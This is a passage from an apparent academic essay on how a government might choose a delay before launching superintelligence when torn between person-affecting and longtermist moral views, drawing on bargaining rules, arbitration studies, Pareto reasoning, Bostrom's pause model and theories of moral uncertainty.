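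Two people haggling over a car both count in the same currency, so there is only one halfway offer. Two governments negotiating the pace of AI could halve either years or risk, and the norm of splitting the difference doesn't settle which. They would probably choose years, because that is what people talk about. They might also settle on ten years because it is a round number. A focal point helps people who need to agree quickly, which can matter a great deal when the alternative is no agreement. It is a weaker reason for a single government that is deciding what to do and has nobody to coordinate with.

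Choosing the midpoint can also save time, because finding it takes seconds, while somebody may launch anyway during a long argument over the terms. But it saves time only if the two numbers are settled. Here one of them depends on the background risk from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, so the two sides would probably argue about that risk instead.

### Dividing only what is in dispute

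An old legal rule gives a better reason to choose the midpoint. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, begin with a passage about two people holding one garment. The first claims all of it and the second claims half, and the ruling awards them three quarters and one quarter. By claiming only half, the second person has conceded the other half to the first, so they split equally only the half that both claim. Proportional division would have given them two thirds and one third.

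In general, each claimant receives what the other concedes plus half of what remains. For an estate E and claims d₁ and d₂, the first claimant gets

x₁ = c₂ + (E − c₁ − c₂)/2

where c₁ is what she concedes (E − d₁, or zero if she claims the whole estate or more) and c₂ is what the other side concedes.

To apply this to the launch date, we can treat the next 40 years as the estate, divided between waiting and life after launch. The longtermists claim the first 29.0 years for waiting and concede the last 11.0. The other side concedes the first 0.67 years (eight months) and claims the rest for life after launch. That leaves 28.3 years in dispute. Adding half of these to the undisputed eight months gives a delay of 14.8 years, the midpoint on the calendar.

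The rule therefore explains why someone might halve the gap between the two favoured delays instead of, for example, halving the longer one. Its answer also doesn't depend on the length of the window. With a 100-year window, the longtermists concede the last 71 years and the answer is still 14.8 years. Dividing the years in proportion to the claims would give a delay of 17.0 years with the 40-year window and 22.6 with the 100-year one, so anyone who favoured a long delay would ask for a long window.

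Exaggerating a claim also gains less under this rule. Aumann and Maschler remark that a claim to more than the whole estate might well be treated as a claim to all of it, because nobody can get more than there is. The rule would then treat a longtermist demand for 100 years out of 40 as a demand for all 40, and the delay would be 20.3 years. This protection depends on the 40-year window, which somebody has to choose on other grounds.

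Aumann and Maschler also discuss whether a rule about a disputed garment applies to debts. The two claims to a garment can't both be justified, whereas in a bankruptcy every creditor's claim is valid but there isn't enough money. Some authorities therefore held that the garment ruling was irrelevant to bankruptcy. Aumann and Maschler acknowledge the difference but don't see why it should make the principle inapplicable. A government unsure which moral view is right is closer to the judge in the garment case, while a negotiation between two generations, each with a real interest at stake, looks more like bankruptcy.

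The analogy fails with three claimants. The Talmud considers creditors owed 100, 200 and 300. From an estate of 200 it awards them 50, 75 and 75, which puzzled commentators for centuries. Aumann and Maschler found that any two of the creditors share their joint award by the garment rule. For instance, the creditors owed 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The smaller claimant concedes 25, and they split the remaining 100 equally and end up with 50 and 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that every bankruptcy problem has exactly one solution with this property. But money can be divided among creditors, while the longtermist and the person who favours 11 years have to wait the same number of years. So extending the garment rule to more claimants doesn't settle what to do when a third view joins.

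### Do arbitrators split the difference?

Arbitrators in pay disputes have faced a version of this problem for decades. In conventional arbitration, a union and an employer each state a position and the arbitrator imposes whatever wage she thinks fair. Critics complained that arbitrators just chose the midpoint, which gave both sides a reason to hold extreme positions and concede nothing beforehand. Several American states responded with final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one of the two offers unchanged, so a party that makes an unreasonable offer risks losing outright.

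Awards near the middle don't prove that arbitrators split the difference, as Farber (1981) pointed out in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*. If both sides can guess what an arbitrator considers fair, they will make offers on either side of it, and the award will fall between them even if she ignores the offers. The two explanations are hard to separate in real cases because the same facts influence the offers and the award.

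The obvious remedy is an experiment in which the offers vary independently of the facts. Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, did this with 25 invented wage disputes. Each described inflation, pay rises in comparable contracts, local and national wages, the firm's finances and two final offers. In one, a broadcasting company offered 1.4% while its union asked for 13.2%, with inflation at 11% and pay in similar contracts rising by about 8%. According to their 1984 working paper, they sent the cases to 584 arbitrators, 64 of whom returned 1,522 usable decisions.

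The model that fitted best made each award a weighted average of what the arbitrator thought appropriate on the facts and what the parties had offered. Simply splitting the difference between the offers was a special case of this model, and the data did not support it. In *Arbitrator decision making*, Bazerman and Farber (1985) report from the same 25 cases that the arbitrators always gave more weight to the facts than to the offers, and that the weight on the facts grew as the offers moved further apart.

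Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, objected that the offers in invented cases could be absurd given the facts. About a quarter of the awards exactly equalled one side's offer, and he took this as evidence that arbitrators follow offers even when they contain no information. The analysis also excluded awards at or beyond either side's offer, so its conclusions about compromise rested on about 62% of the decisions.

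Bloom ran his own experiment with four real disputes over police pay in New Jersey. Arbitrators received case files that were identical except for the two sides' offers. In all four towns, higher offers led to higher average awards. In a regression that included both the facts and the offers, the average of the two offers had a weight of 0.88, statistically indistinguishable from 1, and the differences between the towns no longer mattered. He concluded that arbitrators as a group split the difference.

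That conclusion rests on 55 awards from 527 mailings. With a standard error of 0.28, the weight could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4, and at the lower end the facts could still matter a good deal. Only eight of the 55 awards fell exactly on the midpoint. Bloom thought that arbitrators did consider the facts, as their written reasons suggested, but weighed them so differently from one another that the effect looked like noise. They may have used the offers to judge what range both sides could accept.

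In large commercial disputes, arbitrators seldom seem to award about half of what was claimed. AAA-ICDR, the American Arbitration Association and its international division, counted 2,547 awards between businesses in 2017. According to CCBJ's *Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR)*, only 5.5% of claimants got between 41% and 60% of their claim, while nearly 57% got more and over 37% got less or nothing. The association sells arbitration, so it has an interest in refuting the complaint that arbitrators split the difference. Its figures also compare awards with the claim, not with both sides' final positions, so they can't be compared directly with the wage studies. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, by Franck, van Aaken and colleagues, reports experiments with international arbitrators that also cast doubt on routine splitting. Still, *Putting the Baby to Rest* cites a 2011 study by the research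 organisation RAND in which 70% of the in-house lawyers surveyed thought arbitrators split the difference.

Bloom (1987) observes in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* that if arbitration awards simply averaged the offers, both sides' best offers would always be extreme and every dispute would go to arbitration. But fewer than a third do, and final offers are usually within a few percentage points of each other. The parties seem to expect an outlandish demand to carry little weight.

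Farber still thought that an arbitrator who responds to demands could discourage concessions, and proposed a "closed-offer" procedure that would make the award independent of the parties' bargaining positions. A government could do the same by having someone calculate both favoured delays from agreed estimates instead of asking each side for a number. Halving the gap would then reward nobody for demanding 58 years, but it would still reward anyone who got the estimate of background risk lowered to 0.01%. People would therefore have to accept the estimates in advance, as well as the rule and its scale.

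When offers are far apart, wage arbitrators can also look at inflation, at what similar firms pay and at whether the employer can afford a rise. Eight months and 29 years are far apart too, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so there are no comparable settlements to consult. An arbitrator who distrusted both numbers would have to judge each delay by what it does for each view.

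## Which delays could be improved on for both views at once?

A government can start by discarding any delay that is worse than some other delay on both views. Economists usually apply the Pareto standard to people, but it can also apply to moral views. A change of policy is then a Pareto improvement if the new policy is better on at least one view and worse on none.

In the worked example, launching in eight months instead of today is better on both views, because average life expectancy rises slightly and so does the chance of a surviving future. But it isn't better for everyone alive, since someone with 20 expected years left does best if launch is today. The person-affecting average already includes her loss along with the gains of the young, so comparing only the views leaves out her objection.

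Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, turns this into a requirement for anyone unsure which moral view is right. If one option is at least as good as another on every view she gives any credence to, and better on at least one, she should rank it higher overall. He compares options by their expected value, before anyone knows how they will turn out.

That is controversial for people. Riedener discusses an example from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve in which two people can have 20 units of good each, or enter a lottery that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. The lottery gives each an expected 20.5 units but is certain to end in inequality, so an egalitarian may prefer the equal split. Riedener can think of no convincing parallel for moral views, and it is hard to see what one would be, since a view has no life that could go badly when decisions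 favor another view.

### When only the length can vary

Suppose the only choice is how long to wait, and each view's curve rises to its favoured delay and then falls, as both curves do in the worked example. There, a longer wait is better on both views below eight months, and a shorter one is better on both above 29 years. In between, a longer wait is worse on the person-affecting view and a shorter one is worse on the longtermist view, so any change is worse on one of them. Every delay from eight months to 29 years, including those two, is therefore Pareto-optimal.

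The government's ten-year delay is therefore Pareto-optimal, but so are nine months, 28 years and all five of the halfway delays. Pareto-optimality gives no reason to prefer the midpoint to the others. Adding more views can't narrow the range of Pareto-optimal delays, because it runs from the shortest favoured delay to the longest. If somebody who favours 100 years joins, the range extends to 100 years.

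However, if the background risk were above about 0.8% a year, the longtermist view would favour a delay of less than ten years, so a ten-year delay would be too long on both views and would fall outside the range.

A fair coin toss between the two favoured delays does worse on both views than any fixed delay from about 6 to 16.5 years, including the ten-year delay. These limits are the delays found earlier to halve the longtermist view's gain and the person-affecting view's loss, because a fair toss gives each view the average of its best and worst results.

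Weighting the coin doesn't solve the problem. If the early launch has an 80% chance of winning, the toss yields about 1,035 life-years and 84.3%, and every fixed delay from two and a half to nine years is better on both views. This is because launching after eight months misses the large safety gains that a little more delay would bring, while waiting 29 years includes many late years that add almost nothing to safety.

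### When policies differ in more than length

Real policies also differ in when the delay happens. In Bostrom's multiphase model, Phase 1 lasts until somebody could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't distinguish sharply from superintelligence. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause after that point. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then test the actual system and use its abilities in their own work, but he expects the easy discoveries to run out.

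In his scenarios, safety work in Phase 1 removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year. In Phase 2 the yearly rate is 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first 3.6 months of a pause therefore remove about 30% of the remaining risk, while 3.6 months of Phase 1 remove 1.5% or 3%. A pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk by 48%, which would take more than six years of Phase 1 at the faster rate and nearly 13 at the slower one.

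Applying these rates to the worked example changes which delays can be improved on for both views. Suppose nobody could launch for five years anyway, the risk starts at 20%, and the Phase 1 rate is 10%. A government could slow development by another five years and launch as soon as the system is ready, which reproduces the original ten-year delay, or it could leave development alone and pause once the system is ready.

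| Policy | Launch (years from now) | Catastrophe risk at launch | Expected life-years per person now alive | Chance of a surviving future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowing, no pause | 5 | 11.8% | 1,094 | 87.8% |
| Slow development by five years, no pause | 10 | 7.0% | 1,023 | 92.1% |
| No slowing, pause of 1.3 years | 6.3 | 6.2% | 1,128 | 93.2% |
| No slowing, pause of five years | 10 | 4.2% | 1,054 | 94.9% |

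The ten-year slowdown was Pareto-optimal when length was the only choice. If a government can also choose when the delay happens, the 1.3-year pause is better on both views and ends almost four years sooner. Even a government committed to ten years would do better on both views by placing the five extra years after the system exists.

The gap between the two views also shrinks, from 28 years to less than six. If nobody can change the pace of development, the person-affecting view favours a pause of about six months, and the longtermist view favours one of 6.3 years, the point at which progress drops to 2% a year. The views still conflict over Phase 1. A longtermist would like to slow development as well, because the model lets early safety work continue at 10% a year for as long as Phase 1 lasts. Bostrom's person-affecting calculations often recommend hurrying through Phase 1 and then pausing.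 Compared with the third policy in the table, skipping the five years of Phase 1 and pausing for 1.3 years would give the living 87 more expected life-years but lower the chance of a surviving future by nearly four percentage points.

All this depends on the windfall, because if progress stayed at 10% a year throughout, a year of pause would be worth no more than a year of slower development. Nobody has observed a Phase 2, and the rates are Bostrom's assumptions.

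His results for the best pause cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, which are the dates at which progress slows down. With a 20% initial risk, the best pause across his eight scenarios ranges from none at all to 1.3 years. (These calculations also discount the future, treat life after launch as better than life now, and give extra years diminishing value, unlike the simpler sums above.)

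A pause of any fixed length can also do worse than a policy that responds to evidence. Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The developer launches early if the tests go well and waits if they don't. In one scenario, testing moves the average launch from 1.30 to 1.09 years into the pause without changing the average risk of 9.1%. In another, launch comes nearly two years later but the average risk falls from 20.2% to 17.3%, which suits both views if the background risk is only 0.1% a year. In a third, the average launch comes two years sooner but the risk is 1.5 percentage points higher, so a longtermist would prefer the fixed pause.

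### When halfway is worst for both

The claim that every intermediate delay is Pareto-optimal relied on curves with a single peak. Suppose instead that a 12-year safety programme cuts the catastrophe risk from 20% to 1% on its last day, with no reduction before or after. The background risk is still 0.1% a year.

| Policy | Expected life-years per person now alive | Chance of a surviving future |
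|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 1,120 | 80.0% |
| Wait six years | 970 | 79.5% |
| Wait 12 years | 1,037 | 97.8% |
| Toss a coin between now and 12 years | 1,079 | 88.9% |

The person-affecting view favours launching at once and the longtermist view favours a 12-year delay. The halfway delay is worse than either on both views, because people die during the wait and the launch is no safer. No delay other than the two favoured ones passes the Pareto test. A coin toss between those two does pass, so here it is the only way to compromise between the views.

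Bostrom expects the opposite, with the gains concentrated at the start of the pause, but some safety plans resemble the 12-year programme. He reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. That plan would achieve little if the delay ended while the geniuses were still children.

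A pause of the right length can also be badly designed. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and several of them waste the time. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to try again when it would help. Regulation may turn into box-ticking that crowds out real safety work. Development may carry on in secret or in less cooperative countries. If ten years pass this way and the risk is still 20%, people now alive can expect 881 life-years and the chance of a surviving future is 79.2%, so both views would rather have launched at once.

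Other failures raise the risk itself. An exemption for national security could push the work into military hands, with less oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a ban on new systems, lifting the ban could cause a sudden leap more dangerous than steady progress. If the risk at launch had risen to 25% after ten years, the two figures would be 827 life-years and 74.3%.

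Compromising on how strictly to enforce a pause is therefore risky too, because a half-enforced ban could easily be worse on both views than a strict one or none. Bostrom warns that without tight enforcement, an international ban would leave AI development to the states that refuse to join and to secret programmes run by those that cheat. With tight enforcement, development could not continue anywhere, so the ban might become permanent, and the enforcers might acquire dangerous powers. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he puts current leads at a few months. He also admits that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for instance by attracting money for safety research. He gives no probabilities for any of the fourteen failures, so they are better evidence about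 how to design a pause than about whether to have one.

### What a single consistent ranking requires

Since the Pareto criterion leaves so many delays to choose from, a government might add further requirements in the hope of narrowing the choice. The economist John Harsanyi proved the classic result about such requirements in 1955. If each individual's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

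John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms concern choices between gambles. A ranking must be complete (it compares any two options) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). It must be continuous, so that no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny probability of it settles every comparison. It must also satisfy independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble with the same odds between B and C.

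To see how the result applies to launch dates, write each policy as a pair of numbers, E for expected life-years and V for the chance of a surviving future. Respect for unanimity means that policies with the same pair must rank equally, so the overall value W depends on nothing else. Independence and continuity mean that the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A function with that property has to be linear, which gives

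W = a·E + b·V

up to a constant. Both weights are positive, because an improvement on one view with no loss on the other must count as an improvement.

Riedener proves a version of this for moral views, building on a theorem by the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler. If someone's overall ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Riedener's Pareto condition, it ranks options by expected value: the option's value on each view, multiplied by the person's credence in that view, and summed across views. This rules out several other ways of handling moral uncertainty, such as following whichever view has the most credence. Under that rule, a government that is 60% confident in the person-affecting view would be indifferent between two policies that are equally good for the living, even if one gave humanity a far better future. Letting the other view break ties fixes this problem,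 but Riedener shows that the revised rule violates the axioms.

The theorem also rules out a natural defence of intermediate delays, that a cautious government should avoid doing very badly on either view. Riedener considers a rule that gives extra weight to low scores before averaging across views, and finds that it violates independence. He doesn't argue at length for independence itself, so a government that wants this kind of caution could give up the axiom. A government that keeps the axiom can still choose a middle delay if the curves are shaped as in the worked example. In the 12-year programme, it would launch at once if a percentage point of V were worth less than about five expected life-years, and wait 12 years if a point were worth more. It would never strictly prefer the coin toss, because the value of a toss is only the average of the two results.

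The axioms don't determine the weights. In the worked example, a ten-year delay is best if one percentage point in the chance of a surviving future is worth about 26 expected life-years per living person. If it is worth 8 life-years, the best delay is 4.4 years, and if it is worth 53, the best delay is 14.8 years. Every intermediate delay is best at some rate. How to choose the rate, and whether credences or stakes should set it, is a separate question.

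The axioms require the number of life-years a percentage point is worth to stay the same when the facts change, and the midpoint in years fails that requirement. Choosing the midpoint is equivalent to valuing a percentage point at about 53 life-years when the background risk is 0.1%, 22 when it is 1%, and 128 when it is 0.01%, so no fixed pair of weights always yields the midpoint.

Completeness may be too strong a requirement, because it needs an exact rate for comparing the person-affecting and longtermist views, and Riedener doubts that all plausible views can be compared that precisely. Someone who thinks they can't be compared at all would rank one delay above another only when both views agree, which leads back to the Pareto range. Riedener rejects that extreme but expects some gaps in the ranking. A government might then be able to say that a ten-year delay is better than a 25-year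 one, for example, but not be able to rank ten years against eight.

Riedener defines the rate, which compares value between views, partly by the overall ranking itself, in roughly the way economists infer a person's utilities from her choices between gambles. He denies that this is circular, because the axioms are substantive claims that could be false. That seems right, but because the rate depends on the ranking, a government can't get the rate from the theorem and use it to work out how long to wait.

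### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Both results assume that unanimity should settle a question. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that it shouldn't when people agree on what to prefer but not on why. He calls such unanimity spurious because people's reasons differ, even though each person's reasons may be good. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

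Negotiators over AI could easily agree only because their forecasts differ. Suppose the alternatives are a fixed five-year delay and an open-ended treaty. One faction, which holds the person-affecting view, expects the treaty to collapse after a year and prefers it because a one-year delay gives the living 1,121 expected life-years instead of 1,094. The longtermist faction expects the treaty to hold for 29 years and prefers it because the chance of survival would be 96.2% instead of 87.8%. But no single forecast of the treaty's length, even a probabilistic one, would make both factions prefer it, so at least one would be signing because of a mistaken forecast.

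Riedener discusses a similar case, in which one man is certain it will rain tomorrow, another is certain it will snow, and they bet £100 each. He replies that the worry doesn't affect his condition for moral views, because he stipulates that the probabilities are correct. They may differ between views, but they don't reflect anybody's false beliefs. The reply works for a single government that uses one set of estimates to work out what each view recommends. It doesn't help the two factions, whose agreement on a treaty wouldn't mean much unless they first agreed on the estimates.

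Mongin's objection extends beyond false beliefs, because he argues that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone agrees on the facts. Both views prefer a ten-year delay to the coin toss, but for different reasons. One preference is based on the years of people now alive, and the other on the survival of humanity. On Mongin's account, their agreement isn't enough to justify the delay until somebody examines those reasons. Here both reasons are sound, because a ten-year delay does give the living more expected life and humanity a better chance of survival, and neither reason undermines the other.

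A strictly enforced pause could fare worse in the examination. Mongin points out that everyone might prefer one route for a new motorway without considering its environmental effects, and that unanimous preference is poor evidence about anything the parties left out. E(t) counts years of life and V(t) counts surviving futures, but neither counts the freedom people might lose to the control apparatus Bostrom fears. A pause that created such an apparatus could therefore be an improvement on both views as modelled here and still be a bad idea.

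## Should the view with more at stake move the delay further?

Every delay between eight months and 29 years is best at some exchange rate between life-years for people now alive and the chance that humanity survives. To choose a delay, a government has to set that rate, and it could base it on its credence in each view, on how much is at stake under each view, or on both. Someone who thinks ten years is too short will probably point to the stakes, because about eight billion people are alive today and far more could live in the future if humanity survives.

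### Following the most credible view

The simplest rule is to act on whichever moral theory you think is most likely to be true, regardless of the stakes. Gustafsson and Torpman defended it in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). Many people already do something like this when they call themselves Kantians or libertarians and try to live accordingly.

A government that was 51% confident in the person-affecting view would launch after eight months, and one that was 49% confident would wait 29 years. No split of confidence between the two views could lead to a ten-year delay, because the rule always selects the delay that is best under one of them.

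The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the government has 40% credence in the person-affecting view and 60% in longtermism, but splits the 60% equally between the total view and a critical-level view, on which adding a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Launch comes after eight months if these count as two theories, because the person-affecting view is then the favourite, and after 29 years if they count as one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, isn't much troubled by such cases. He replies that anyone who feels the two versions belong together must have some principle for grouping theories, and can apply it before looking for a favourite.

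The usual objection to following the theory you find most likely is that it ignores how much is at stake on each theory. In Gustafsson's example, you slightly favour a theory on which option A is worth 5 and option B is worth 4. On its rival, A is worth 1 and B is worth 4. Following your favoured theory means choosing A, which gains one unit if you are right and loses three if you are wrong. But Gustafsson points out that comparing the gain with the loss assumes that both theories measure value in the same units, and moral theories typically don't provide a way to convert between their units.

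### Weighing each view by its credence

The main rival rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a view favours an option, and the rule adds these numbers up across views, weighted by credence, as Riedener's expected value does. In *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, Hänni and Popper (2023) give the example of someone with 20% credence that animal welfare counts as much as human welfare and 80% that it doesn't count at all. Eating meat increases her welfare by 10 units and reduces the animal's by 100. The meal is therefore worth 10 if animals don't count and −90 if they do, which gives a weighted average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. Abstaining is worth zero, so under this rule she should abstain even though she is fairly sure there is nothing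 wrong with the meal.

For a launch after t years, the sum is

W(t) = (1 − c) · E(t) + c · K · V(t)

where c is the credence in the longtermist view and K is the value of a surviving future, in life-years per person now alive. With equal credences, W is highest at about 10.6 years if K is about 2,900. That is roughly what another 2,900 years of history would contain if the population stayed at its present size.

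The rule can select an intermediate delay here only because the two curves are not straight lines. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) discusses a donor called James who can't decide between a charity for the poor and one for animals, a position in which many people want to split the money. If each extra pound does as much good as the last, then under the rule he should give everything to whichever charity has the higher expected value, unless the two tie. In the worked example, extra years of safety work bring diminishing returns, so a government, unlike James, has a reason to choose an intermediate delay.

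K is the hard part because it requires a common unit. Gustafsson illustrates this with average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average wellbeing. If one unit of average wellbeing counts the same as one unit of total wellbeing, the average view hardly affects most decisions, and he thinks any other rate is arbitrary and even less plausible. The person-affecting and longtermist views are easier to compare. Both count an extra year for someone already alive, but only the longtermist view also counts years in lives that may never begin. So it seems natural to use a year of an existing person's life as the unit.

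### How far the size of the future moves the answer

Bostrom claimed in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies a future of at least 10^16 lives. At 73 years each, those lives come to about 91 million life-years for every person now alive. That is more than 30,000 times 2,900, the value at which the best delay is 10.6 years. With K at 91 million and equal credences, the best delay is less than a day short of the longtermist's 29 years.

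Lowering the credence in longtermism makes little difference until it is tiny:

| Credence in the longtermist view | Best delay (years) | Expected life-years per person now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 29.0 | 692 |
| 1 in 100 | 28.9 | 695 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27.4 | 717 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18.5 | 871 |
| 1 in 32,000 | 10.6 | 1,013 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.8 | 1,096 |

A government that accepts this arithmetic and still picks a delay of about ten years must be roughly 99.997% sure of the person-affecting view. It must be surer still if the future is larger. If humanity lasted a billion years at its present size, even a credence of 1 in 100,000 in the view with more at stake would give a delay of about 19 years.

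Greaves and Ord (2017) found the same pattern more generally in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*. (A population axiology is a theory of how good it is for there to be more or fewer people with better or worse lives.) They showed that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value pushes a decision maker towards whatever the total view or a critical-level view recommends, even if she has little credence in either. This happens because the gap in value between two options keeps growing with the number of extra people on those views, but not on many rival views. Launch dates are an extreme case because the extra people are all of future humanity.

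The stakes for the living may also be larger than the example assumes. Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out more radical possibilities, such as uploading minds to computers and keeping backups. If each living person could expect about 44 million years after a successful launch, equal credences would again give a delay of a little over ten years, even with 10^16 future lives weighed against them. This assumes that each living person values the forty-millionth year as much as the fortieth, but Bostrom's own later models assume that extra years matter less the more of them a person has. The total view doesn't need that assumption, because it spreads the years over many separate lives of ordinary length.

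### Is it fanatical to wait 29 years?

Philosophers call a decision fanatical when a very small probability of an enormous payoff determines it. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but she gives nearly all her time and money to helping them because there are about 10^19 of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that her behaviour arguably seems inappropriate. They raise a similar worry about Greaves and Ord's result. According to the "repugnant conclusion", a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Someone who maximises expected value may have to act as if this were true because of a slight credence in the total view.

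But ignoring every unlikely view seems wrong too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also describe a person who is almost certain that only consequences matter, but who still hesitates to kill one innocent person for a slightly greater good because she might be wrong. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory which avoids fanaticism will be "timid", meaning that no increase in the size of a prize, however large, can justify even a tiny reduction in the chance of winning it. Others respond by putting an upper limit on value, or by allowing people to give outlandish possibilities no credence at all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave the question open.

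Each of these solutions has an awkward effect on launch dates. If the government disregarded any view with a credence below 1%, a drop in credence from 1.01% to 0.99% would shorten the delay from almost 29 years to eight months. A limit on the value of the future avoids this jump, but the delay then depends on the limit. With equal credences, a limit of 2,900 life-years per living person gives a delay of 10.6 years, and a limit of 20,000 gives 23 years. Someone would have to justify choosing one limit over the other.

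The charge of fanaticism applies only to the lower rows of the table. A government with 20% or 50% credence in longtermism isn't acting on a remote possibility, and under the common unit it should still wait almost 29 years. So someone who wants to defend a ten-year delay has to dispute the common unit, because rejecting fanaticism isn't enough.

### Giving each view an equal say

Normalisation keeps the weighting by credence and drops the common unit. To normalise by range, a decision maker rescales each view so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same size for every view. In the worked example, which covers delays from eight months to 29 years, that gap is 429 expected life-years on the person-affecting view and 14.9 percentage points in the chance of a surviving future on the longtermist view. Treating those gaps as equal makes a surviving future worth about 2,900 life-years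 per living person, the figure used earlier. With equal credences, the best delay is 10.6 years. Living people then have a life expectancy of about 1,013 years, humanity's chance of a surviving future is 92.5%, and the result on each view is about three quarters of the way from its worst to its best.

The recommended delay also changes gradually with credence, unlike under the favourite-theory rule. A government that is 80% confident in the person-affecting view would wait 4.1 years, and one that is 20% confident would wait about 20 years.

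A second method gives both views' scores the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Gustafsson explains this as giving two theories with the same credence an equal say. If the options are evenly spaced delays between the two favoured ones, the resulting delay is 11.6 years. Variance depends on the list of options, but the effect is small in this example. If the options are eight months, one to five years in yearly steps, and 29 years, the resulting delay is 11.2 years.

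Adding a bad option can matter much more. A permanent ban is the worst option on both views, since it leaves people alive today with 40 expected years and humanity with no chance of a surviving future. Yet including it when normalising by range shortens the best delay from 10.6 years to 5.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt noticed the same problem in a case about grants, where one absurd application changes the ranking of the serious ones. They suggest measuring the spread over only the Pareto-optimal options, which would exclude the ban.

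The deeper objection is that giving the views an equal say ignores real differences in stakes. Suppose superintelligence could extend life expectancy from 40 years to only 60. The person-affecting view would then favour waiting 10.8 years, and each living person would lose only 2.9 expected life-years if the wait were extended to 29 years, compared with 429 before. Normalising by range treats the smaller loss like the larger one. It gives a delay of 18.1 years and implies that a surviving future is worth about 81 life-years per living person. The implied value of the human future has fallen by a factor of 36 because superintelligence would extend living people's lives by less, which makes no sense if the government is comparing quantities of the same thing.

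A defender of normalisation can reply that nobody can say one view has more at stake without first choosing an exchange rate between the two. That reply is weaker here than for other pairs of theories, because the person-affecting and longtermist views share a unit, the life-year of an existing person. To get a delay of 10.6 years with equal credences and 10^16 future lives, one would have to hold that such a life-year matters about 32,000 times as much on the person-affecting view as on the longtermist one, and it's hard to think of a reason for that number.

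A better reply uses Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's distinction between two senses of "stakes". Even without a common unit, some decisions can matter much more than a typical decision by a view's own standards. If a government normalises over many decisions at once, each view gets equal influence overall, with more of it on the decisions that matter most by that view's standards. The loss of 2.9 life-years would then count for much less than the loss of 429. But the government has to choose which decisions to include. It can't use all possible ones, because some theories have no best possible option. On the total view, for instance, a larger happy population would always be better. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord get round this by weighting the possible options by probability, but Gustafsson, following Marcus Pivato, says that they don't justify the weights they need.

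Gustafsson's main argument against normalisation is not about the size of the stakes. Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories, and a new paper will raise one of them to 60%, though you don't know which. You will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. With only two options, normalising gives each theory's preferred option a 1 and the other a 0, so you follow the theory you now have 60% credence in and take the risk.

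Before the paper appears, the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on either theory, because if a theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it. Always taking the safe option is worth 4, so the plan is worse by the standards of both theories. The favourite-theory rule recommends the same plan, which is why Gustafsson no longer defends the rule.

One escape is to normalise once, at the start, over all the plans available. Gustafsson rejects this because options that are no longer available would affect what you should do now, and because he sees no reason to privilege the starting date. That seems right for one person's conscience, but a government might well want an exchange rate that it can't revise every time the menu changes. It could still respond to new moral arguments by changing its credences. Hänni and Popper draw a similar requirement from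 Harsanyi's theorem. The weights on the views can be anything, including zero for all but one, but must stay the same across decisions until the decision maker learns something new. A government that normalised afresh for each decision would break this requirement. (They show that Nash's bargaining rule breaks it too.)

### The argument from flat peaks

Another argument for intermediate delays is meant to avoid the question of units. If a view's curve is smooth and peaks at some date after today, it is almost level near the peak, so a short move away loses almost nothing. If an eight-month delay is extended by one year, the living lose about 1.7 expected life-years each. They lose about 6 if it is extended by two years and about 23 if by four. The loss at first grows roughly with the square of the move, while the gain on the other view grows steadily from the start.

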